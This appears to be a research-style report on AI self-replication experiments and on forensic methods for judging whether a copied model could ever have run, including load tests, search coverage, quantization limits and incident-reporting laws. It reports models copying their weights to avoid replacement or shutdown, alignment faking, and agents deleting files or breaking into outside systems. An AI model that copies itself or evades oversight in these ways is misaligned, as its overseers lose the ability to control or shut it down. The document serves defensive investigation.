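This explanation covers only the Qwen models, because only they used a second agent. They left 33 of the 130 silent copies. The Claude and GPT models, which left the other 97, worked as single agents and, according to Air and colleagues, had enough context for the whole task. Air and colleagues give no general cause for the 97, and they don't describe examining any of the silent copies later, such as by trying to start them by hand. They have published their experiment records, so somebody could sort the failures by cause.

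### What counted as copying the weights

A run passed this milestone if the agent "copied weights from host to target". Air and colleagues don't describe any check that every shard arrived, that the file sizes were right or that the checksums matched. They also don't explain how they scored runs in which the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which the definition doesn't quite fit.

The weights milestone did not check that the copy was complete, and the results for Qwen3.6-27B make this more worrying. All 27 runs that found the files passed the milestone, but 11 of them never launched vLLM. If a transfer of the weights timed out in any of those 11 runs, that run must have passed with an unfinished copy. But all 11 may have run out of context instead, or the transfer that timed out may have been of something else, such as the vLLM software.

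Some of the 130 silent copies may therefore have been incomplete, and a copy with a missing shard normally can't start. In that case, 42% would underestimate the share of complete copies that answered. For example, if 30 of the silent copies were incomplete, 94 of the 194 complete copies answered, or 48%.

The last milestone may also make the rate look too low. In the study's list of milestones, "model responding" in a chain of copies includes launching the next agent. Elsewhere in the study, a run counts as a success whether or not the copy can continue the chain. If Air and colleagues applied the stricter rule, a copy that answered but launched nothing would count as not responding.

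All nine first-stage copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B answered, compared with 10 of 22 in the second stage and 6 of 16 in the third, where an earlier copy did the copying. The machines that did the copying in those later stages had a setup built by an agent, with its own folders and startup scripts. That setup may have been harder to reproduce, which might help explain the lower rates. Repeated copying is unlikely to have gradually damaged the model, since an ordinary file transfer doesn't lose precision and each new stage began from a copy that had answered.

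### How much silence adds to the evidence for a fault

Suppose investigators have a copy that never answered, and want to know whether its files are faulty. If a faulty copy never answers, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of a fault, given silence = odds before / share of sound copies that stay silent

The table applies this to a copy that investigators would otherwise give, for example, a 10% chance of being faulty (odds of 1 to 9). The shares come from the Palisade counts, with every copy that reached the target counted as sound.

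| Agent that made the copy | Share of copies that stayed silent | Chance of a fault, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 10% |
| All agents together | 58% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 39% |

Silence from a copy made by GPT-5 is not evidence of a fault, because all of GPT-5's copies in the tests were silent. If a copy made by Opus 4.6 is silent, there is reason to suspect a fault, though a fault is still less likely than not. If some of the silent copies in the tests were faulty, the share of sound copies that stay silent is smaller, and silence is somewhat stronger evidence of a fault.

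### Fudan University's 32 systems

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai made one part of the task easier by giving their agents credentials for requesting a second machine, so the agents did not have to break into one. The researchers built 32 systems, each using the same agent program with a different model, and gave each system ten trials. They report that 11 of the 32 systems produced at least one working copy of themselves.

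The best two systems, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in 70% of their trials. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct succeeded in 30%. These figures include trials that failed before the weights arrived, so the share of transferred copies that ran was at least this high. For example, if Mistral-Large transferred its weights in only eight of its ten trials, seven of those eight copies ran.

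An earlier Fudan experiment with two models had similar results. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, a Llama model with 70 billion weights produced working copies in five of ten trials, and a Qwen model with 72 billion did so in nine of ten.

The other 21 of the 32 systems never succeeded, and the main reason seems to be that the models doing the copying weren't capable enough. No model with an average score of 39 or less on LiveBench, a general test of language models, produced a working copy. The correlation between LiveBench score and success rate was 0.694, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Pan and colleagues also sorted the obstacles that arose in nine of the successful systems into three kinds, none of which is a fault in the weights: commands that didn't suit the situation, commands that needed software or settings the agent had not prepared, and commands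 the agent used incorrectly.

A time limit ended many trials that might have continued. Pan and colleagues stopped the agent after two hours for models with more than 30 billion weights and after 40 minutes for smaller ones, so an agent that needed five more minutes counted as a failure. They compare the limit to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape. A real incident has no set limit, and an unnoticed copy may have days.

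A copied model may have run even on a machine that seems to have too little memory. In these tests, Mistral-Large ran in seven trials on a target with one 80 GB GPU, while the original machine had seven such GPUs. The model has 123 billion weights, which take up 246 GB at 16 bits each and 123 GB at 8 bits, both too much for the target's GPU. The copy must therefore have used a smaller version of about 4 bits per weight, or kept part of the model in ordinary memory, of which the target had 1 TB.

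Pan and colleagues also deliberately removed some of the target's software tools, restricted its network or left too little disk space, and they report that agents still succeeded in this kind of test. The engine needs all the weights, but an agent can make room for them by deleting other files if the disk is large enough overall. Agents in the study also stopped other programs that got in their way. An investigator who finds too little free space should therefore also look for recent deletions.

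### Passing each step separately

RepliBench, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover four abilities: getting resources, obtaining model weights, setting up copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups when it had ten attempts at each task.

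Ten attempts make a big difference. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when p is 6.7%, so a model can pass by this measure while failing 93% of its attempts. Investigators therefore have reason to find out how many times an agent tried, because one failed installation in a log may be the first of several attempts.

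If an agent has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, it has only a 41% chance of completing all four. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore warns that success on all the RepliBench tasks would not guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. It found that the models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a provider's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines.

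RepliBench does not report how often transferred copies ran. It does help explain the Palisade results, where most of the older Claude and GPT models also failed at setting up the copy. GPT-5 copied the weights 20 times but never launched vLLM.

### Anthropic's installation tests

Anthropic tested installation more closely in October 2026. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman used very different machines. Tom's Hardware lists small Jetson Nano boards, Apple computers, servers with Xeon processors, one of Google's own AI chips, an AMD data-centre GPU and a PC with an RTX 4090. Qwen installed Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

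Success on eight types of hardware doesn't show how often individual attempts succeeded. 华尔街见闻 reports that Qwen3.5-9B at first set up inference on unfamiliar devices only 45% of the time. The researchers then gave each new agent the notes, error logs and strategies of earlier failed agents. Over six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without retraining. Letting the small model ask the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for advice didn't help, because the small model couldn't identify what to ask.

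More than half of the first attempts failed on hardware that later agents could use. An inactive copy on an unusual device is therefore weak evidence that the device can't run the model. Investigators should also search the disk for notes, which may show how far the last attempt got and whether another agent was going to continue.

In a separate test, an agent had to spread through a network of eight rented servers that imitated Android devices. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers installed the first agent on one of the eight, which left seven installations for the agents to make in each trial. They completed 34 of the 35 possible installations.

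That is a success rate of 97%, but the conditions were favourable. All the servers ran the same Android emulator, so a method that worked on one would normally work on the next. The agents also installed Llama 3.1 8B, a small, familiar model that most engines support, while GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server. The result is a good estimate for a capable agent installing a common model on a series of identical machines, but not for a large or unusual model, or for GLM-5.2 copying itself.

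### Tests of whether a model tries to copy itself

Some widely reported results concern a model's willingness to copy itself rather than its ability. Air and colleagues summarise several of these studies:

- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that they would be replaced.
- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its maker would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to take its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.
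- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under pressure to keep a service running. Over half of the models attempted to replicate.

The first two sets of results don't belong in the 42% figure. A test of willingness ends when the model gives the command to copy, so it can use stand-in files with plausible names, which are much safer than real weights. When outsiders can use a model only through its maker's servers, the real weights aren't on the test machine. An "exfiltration" rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that 80% of copies worked, and the absence of a working copy afterwards isn't evidence that real weights would have failed.

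Fudan's experiments partly address this gap. In one scenario, Pan and colleagues gave an agent an unrelated task, during which it came across a plan to shut it down. They report that in some cases the agent then successfully copied itself without being told to. They mainly used models with public weights, which an agent can actually copy and run.

If a folder has the right file names but the files are tiny or contain no valid tensors, somebody may have put stand-ins there for a test or as bait. The checks for pointers and empty shards would reveal this quickly. Such a copy could never have worked, but the agent that took it may not have known that.

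### How easy the targets were

Outside experts have objected that the Palisade tests were too easy. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them to deliberately vulnerable systems. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said in the article that the experiment was closer to automated intrusion than to "machine life". *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a discussion of Fudan's earlier study, accepts that the agents copied their weights and program and adapted to errors, but says they did not meet the stricter standard of METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's tests had a limitation similar to Palisade's. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without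 access to data centres* reports that the researchers removed some security steps.

These objections are mostly about breaking in and acting independently. Weak passwords and deliberate security holes affect how many copies reach a machine, but have little effect on whether a copy runs once there. How well the researchers equipped the targets is a more serious concern for that. The agents in Palisade's tests had administrator rights, enough disk space and GPUs that suited the model. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. A copy on a randomly chosen machine would therefore run much less often than 42% of the time, at least at a useful speed.

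Palisade's main tests also ran the original and the target as separate containers on one server, so the weights didn't have to cross the internet. To check whether this mattered, Air and colleagues rented four ordinary virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model copied itself to the second machine, that copy made another on the third, and the copy on the third made one on the fourth. All three copies worked, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that a model can make working copies over long distances.

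In other respects, the tests may understate how likely copies are to run. Air and colleagues did not tune the agent programs or the instructions for any particular Qwen model, or train any model for the task. A criminal group might do both. The tests also count only what the agent did alone before the test ended. In a real leak, a person with some experience could log in the next day, read the error message and install the missing software. The 42% is best understood as the share of copies that ran on suitable machines without human help within a single test.

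## Weak points in the argument that a copy could never have run

The possibility that somebody repaired a silent copy later weakens any claim that it could never have run anywhere. The usual argument for that claim starts from a broken copy on one machine. Written out in full, it has seven premises:

1. **Time:** the copy was never in a better state than the one in which investigators found it.
2. **Place:** nobody moved it on to another machine.
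3. **Repair:** nobody who had the copy could have obtained the missing part.
4. **Pooling:** no other machine held parts that would have completed it.
5. **Conversion:** nobody had already used it to make another version that worked.
6. **Test:** it failed to load because of a fault in the copy, not in the examiner's software.
7. **Search:** investigators would have found traces of a working copy if there had been any.

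The conclusion follows only if all seven premises are true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 48%. The weaker claim that the copy could not run as found depends only on the premise about the test.

### Earlier states and other machines

At 100 MB per second, a 138 GB model takes about 23 minutes to copy. It could then run for an afternoon before somebody deleted the final shard to free disk space. Investigators would find the same 14 shards they would have found if the final one had never arrived.

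File dates don't reliably show when a shard arrived, because many copying programs keep the original's modification date. A shard dated March may have arrived in June. A continuous record from the arrival of the first file to the discovery of the copy is better evidence, such as the engine's logs, the file system's journal, or the hosting company's external measurements of GPU usage. Regular disk snapshots also help. If every nightly snapshot shows an incomplete set of 14 shards, the copy could have been complete only for some hours between snapshots.

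The machine may also have passed the copy on to another machine. In Air and colleagues' chain of four machines, the two in the middle each received a working copy and passed one on in about an hour. To rule this out, investigators need to know how much data the machine has sent since the copy arrived. If it has sent only 2 GB, it can't have forwarded 138 GB of weights. The figure should come from a router or the hosting company, because an intruder may have changed the machine's own logs.

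Even a complete traffic record would not show the cloning of a virtual disk, because the hosting company's storage system can copy the disk without using the machine's network connection. Investigators should also ask for the company's record of snapshots and clones. For a physical machine, they need to know who had access to the disks.

### Missing parts, partial copies and smaller versions

The argument assumes that nobody could have obtained the missing part, which is nearly always false for a public model. For a secret model, the best evidence is the developer's log of who read which files. If the log is complete and nobody outside the usual staff read the missing part, the copier didn't get it from the storage that the log covers. Backups and copies at other companies need the same check. For example, an employee of one of the developer's customers leaked the miqu model.

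Several incomplete copies, each useless alone, can be combined into a whole model. Suppose two servers each lack one of a model's 15 shards. If the losses are random and independent, there is a 93% chance (14 in 15) that the servers lack different shards and so hold the whole model between them. With three servers, the chance rises to 99.6%. Real losses may be less random. If a program sends the shards in order and always breaks off before the last, every server will lack shard 15, and combining the copies won't help.

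Investigators can find which tensors are missing from all the connected machines by listing every shard on each machine, with its checksum. This works only if they have found all the machines, so they also need connection records from outside the group.

Conversion is easier to overlook, because the working version may have a different name, size and format. *All for 1-Bit* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a 14-billion-weight model from 29.51 GB to 2.92 GB. The smaller version still solves 64.66% of the maths problems in GSM8K, down from 94.77%. A search for files of roughly the original size would miss it. Missing shards can even be a sign of successful conversion, since someone short of disk space may delete each original shard after converting it.

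Evidence against a conversion includes the absence of conversion tools, their logs and half-written output. Many solid-state disks also count the bytes written to them over their lifetime. If investigators have an earlier reading and the counter has risen by only 140 GB since just before a 138 GB copy arrived, only about 2 GB of other data was written to that disk, which leaves almost no room for a second version. Extreme compression also takes processing time, which a usage record should show. Zhao and colleagues' method needed 5.9 hours of GPU time for a model with 7 billion weights. Simple rounding is much quicker and may not cause an obvious peak in usage.

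### A sound load test

A failed load may be the fault of the examiner's software. The leaked miqu files would have failed in the Transformers library on a day when they ran well in llama.cpp. The following procedure separates faults in the copy from faults in the test:

1. Copy the whole disk bit for bit, record a checksum of the image, and work only on duplicates of it. Loading a model can write temporary files and change dates.
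2. Rebuild the original setup from a duplicate, with the same engine, driver, packages and settings, on the same type of GPU. Keep it off the internet. The software might otherwise download a missing tokenizer and make an incomplete copy look complete, and some files can run hidden code.
3. Load a control, which is a working model with the same architecture, file format and number type. If the control fails, the setup is faulty, and a failure of the suspect copy would show nothing.
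4. Start the suspect copy with the command that was on the machine. Save the full log and allow enough time for a slow disk.
5. If the copy starts, check the log for missing tensors and give the model a fixed set of prompts, with the engine set to pick the highest-scoring token every time. Compare the answers with the original model's, or measure the perplexity on ordinary text.
6. If the copy fails, take a fresh duplicate and fix one fault at a time. For example, free some memory, then update the engine, then add a tokenizer, then add the missing shard.

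If the control works and the suspect copy fails in step 4, the copy could not run as found. Step 6 then shows which faults stopped it. If the copy starts as soon as the examiner adds a tokenizer, the missing tokenizer was the only obstacle, and investigators can concentrate on who could have obtained one. If it starts after a repair that used only what was already on the machine, the claim that it could not have run there is false.

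A failure in step 6 is less informative, because the examiner may lack the skill to make the copy work. In the Palisade tests, GPT-5 never managed to run weights that Opus 4.6 could run. The result would be more convincing if a second examiner, using a different engine, also failed.

### What a search can miss

A large search can miss an incident if it leaves out the relevant records, and a 2026 review by Anthropic illustrates this risk. In July, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems three times during security tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, so it could have missed incidents in transcripts it wrongly excluded. None of the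 incidents involved copied weights, but an investigator looking for traces of a working copy faces the same problem.

The first scan used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and they missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Reading the collected transcripts more carefully could not have uncovered this incident, because its transcript wasn't among them.

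Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding known incidents again is a useful check on a search, but finding all four is compatible with a true detection rate of only about 51%. The people who designed the scan also knew what those four incidents looked like. A stricter check is to have someone else plant harmless test traces and count how many the searchers find.

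How much an empty search proves can be estimated. If p is the chance beforehand that a trace exists, and s is the share of possible places covered multiplied by the share of traces the search would detect there:

chance that a trace exists, given an empty search = p × (1 − s) / (1 − p × s)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a trace exists, and a search detects 90% of the traces in the places it covers. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to 8.5% if it covered 70% of the places, and to 2.7% if it covered 99%. Investigators can rarely measure these numbers well, but coverage affects the result enough that they need an inventory of disks, accounts, backups and log sources, with the unsearched ones marked.

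### Cases in which the strongest claim succeeds

If an agent copied stand-in files from a test and could not reach the real weights, the copy could never have run, because there were no weights to repair, pool or convert. Investigators can confirm this by examining the source folder, which should contain the same stand-ins.

Encrypted weights also support the claim if a complete key log and a list of every place that held readable weights show that the copier had access to neither the key nor an unencrypted version. The claim then covers only the period up to the log's date.

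The remaining case is a complete transfer log that shows too few bytes. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and the log shows only 6 GB leaving the developer's network. At 2 bits per weight, the model needs 70 billion × 2 / 8 = 17.5 GB, so 6 GB can't hold all the weights at that precision. Compressing the files wouldn't shrink them to 6 GB, because heavily quantized weights hardly compress.

Two bits is not the lowest possible precision, however. The table gives the minimum size of the model and, where available, the average score that Zhao and colleagues report for LLaMA-3-70B on seven tests:

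| Bits per weight | Size of 70 billion weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 79.08 |
| 2.5 | 21.9 GB | 72.27 |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | – |
| 1 | 8.75 GB | 61.80 |

Plain rounding to one bit scores 24.88, so the score of 61.80 depends on a much more careful method. The one-bit file would also be larger than 8.75 GB, because the one-bit figure applies only to the model's main matrices. Zhao and colleagues' 2.92 GB version of the 14-billion-weight model averages about 1.6 bits per weight.

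To store 70 billion weights in 6 GB, somebody would have to use about 0.69 bits for each. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ShamAN-Q*, explain how a format can go below one bit. It replaces a matrix of m × n weights with two narrower matrices, m × r and n × r, whose entries are all +1 or −1, plus two lists of 16-bit scales:

bits per weight = (r + 16) × (m + n) / (m × n)

For a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 and r = 2,800, this gives 0.6875 bits per weight, so 70 billion weights would take up about 6 GB. It is uncertain whether the resulting model would work well. In tests from *BTC-LLM* (2025), which uses another method, a model with 14 billion weights averaged 72.25 at 16 bits per weight, 71.5 at 0.90, 67.73 at 0.80 and 56.98 at 0.70. Guessing would give about 36. All seven tests were multiple choice, which tends to make damaged models look better than they are.

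Stated bit counts can also be too low. *HBLLM* (2025) gives 1.08 bits per weight for a compressed 70-billion-weight model, which suggests a file of about 9.5 GB. Zhao and colleagues also count the scales and other extra data, and get 3.25 bits for the same method, or about 28 GB for a model of this size. Investigators should therefore rely on actual file sizes.

The 6 GB figure in the log rules out a 2-bit copy, but not a badly degraded copy of the whole model. It also doesn't rule out a smaller model, since 6 GB is enough for 12 billion weights at 4 bits each. If the log showed 0.6 GB, there would be less than 0.07 bits for each of the 70 billion weights, far below anything in these studies, and the claim that the copy could never have run would be much safer.

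A small transfer can be enough if the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the copier can download the public weights elsewhere and needs to take only the changes. People often fine-tune by training small additional matrices. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, a typical set takes up about 0.4 GB, so a logged transfer of only 0.6 GB could include everything secret about the model.

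The log also has to cover every route and every destination, including removable disks. Ordinary traffic counts include some overhead, so the copier received less than the total, which makes the bound safer. Some routers record only a sample of the traffic, so their totals are estimates.

### Fourteen shards, no tokenizer and a 24 GB GPU

Suppose investigators examine a rented server on 10 June. It holds 14 of the 15 shards of a private model with the same dimensions as Llama-2-70B. The tokenizer is missing, as is shard 12, which contains most of six deep layers. The server has a GPU with 24 GB of memory and an internet connection. The customer rented it on 1 June, but the surviving logs begin on 6 June and contain no record of an inference engine starting.

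How far each claim holds depends on where the model came from:

| Claim | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | Trained from scratch, with a private tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| The copy did not run | Supported only from 6 June | Supported only from 6 June |
| It could not run as found | Supported, if a load test confirms it | Supported, if a load test confirms it |
| It could not have run on that server by any means available there | Very doubtful | Plausible, mainly because of the tokenizer |
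| It could never have run anywhere | Unsupported | Unsupported without much more evidence |

The GPU is the least important of the three signs. The 14 shards take up about 128 GB at 16 bits per weight, but only about 16 GB at 2 bits. *ModuLoRA* (2023) described fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model at 2 bits on a 24 GB GPU, and fine-tuning takes more memory than running.

If the model is a version of Llama 2, the tokenizer is public, and so are layers similar enough to replace the missing ones. A skilled person could probably have had a working copy within a day. If each of the three obstacles has a fix available on the same server, together they do little to prove that the copy could never have run.

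If somebody trained the model from scratch, shard 12 has no public source. Removing the six layers might still leave a usable model, so the private tokenizer is the main obstacle. To claim that this copy could never have run anywhere, investigators would need evidence that the tokenizer never left the developer and that nobody reconstructed it. They would also need to account for the first five days of June and for every machine that could have received the files.

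A finding for the fine-tuned model might read:

On 10 June, the engine installed on the server could not start the copy, because shard 12 and the tokenizer were missing. Logs from 6 to 10 June record no start, but no logs survive from 1 to 5 June. The server could have downloaded a tokenizer and run a reduced version of the model. Investigators searched the server and its backups, but not the two machines that had connected to it.

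This wording gives the date, machine and software for the failure, so readers can see which gaps remain. The shorter "The stolen model was unusable" would also cover five days and two machines for which there is no evidence.

Investigators should be equally careful with an agent's own account. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed. One of its automated monitors would have missed the worst of the incidents because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Investigators should likewise treat an agent's note that a copy "failed" as a lead and check it against the engine's logs and the network records.

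### Calling an inert copy a replica

The opposite mistake is to call an inert copy a replica. More than half of the copies in the Palisade tests never answered a request, but a full set of shards on a second machine is still alarming, and an agent may log the copy as a success. After a false report of a replica, responders look for further copies that don't exist, and people may take the next report less seriously.

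Even a reply from the destination machine doesn't prove that the copy was a replica in Pan and colleagues' sense, because the reply may have come from a model on someone else's server. The examiner can check by running a duplicate with all outside connections cut. If the replies stop, the program probably depended on a remote model. The engine's log should also show whether it loaded the original agent's weights.

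Responders can act before settling any of this. Isolating one machine usually does little harm compared with leaving a working copy online, so it makes sense to treat a complete copy as possibly active. They can still describe it in the written finding as a complete copy with no evidence that it ran.

### Reporting laws

The incident-reporting laws of California and New York contain no test of whether a copy could run. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces California's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or theft, counts as such an incident if it "results in death or bodily injury".

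A stolen copy that works but has hurt nobody is therefore not an incident under that part of the definition. Whether the copy ran matters indirectly, because a copy that never produced output is unlikely to injure anyone. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury.

The last part of the definition does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that secretly copied its own weights might meet it even if the copy could not run, although a working copy would be stronger evidence of the risk.

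New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. The text from the New York State Senate has the same four-part definition. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

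The state of the copy would have mattered more under an earlier version of the New York law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that this version counted the compromise or release of weights as an incident if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A copy that nobody could decrypt would have been weak evidence of increased risk.

Both states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publicly called a stolen copy unusable without testing it might have trouble relying on that exception.

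The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, is much broader. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, a model's weights "or associated assets" from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. The code doesn't require an injury or a working copy, so the 14 shards would count if it covers the model. The definition doesn't make clear whether encrypted weights count as weights.

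The code has a separate term, "near miss", for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. An attempt that failed before anyone reached the weights would probably count as one. A copy outside secure storage would not, even if it could not run, because the transfer has already happened. The company can send its first report before anyone knows whether the copy could run, and must then update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.
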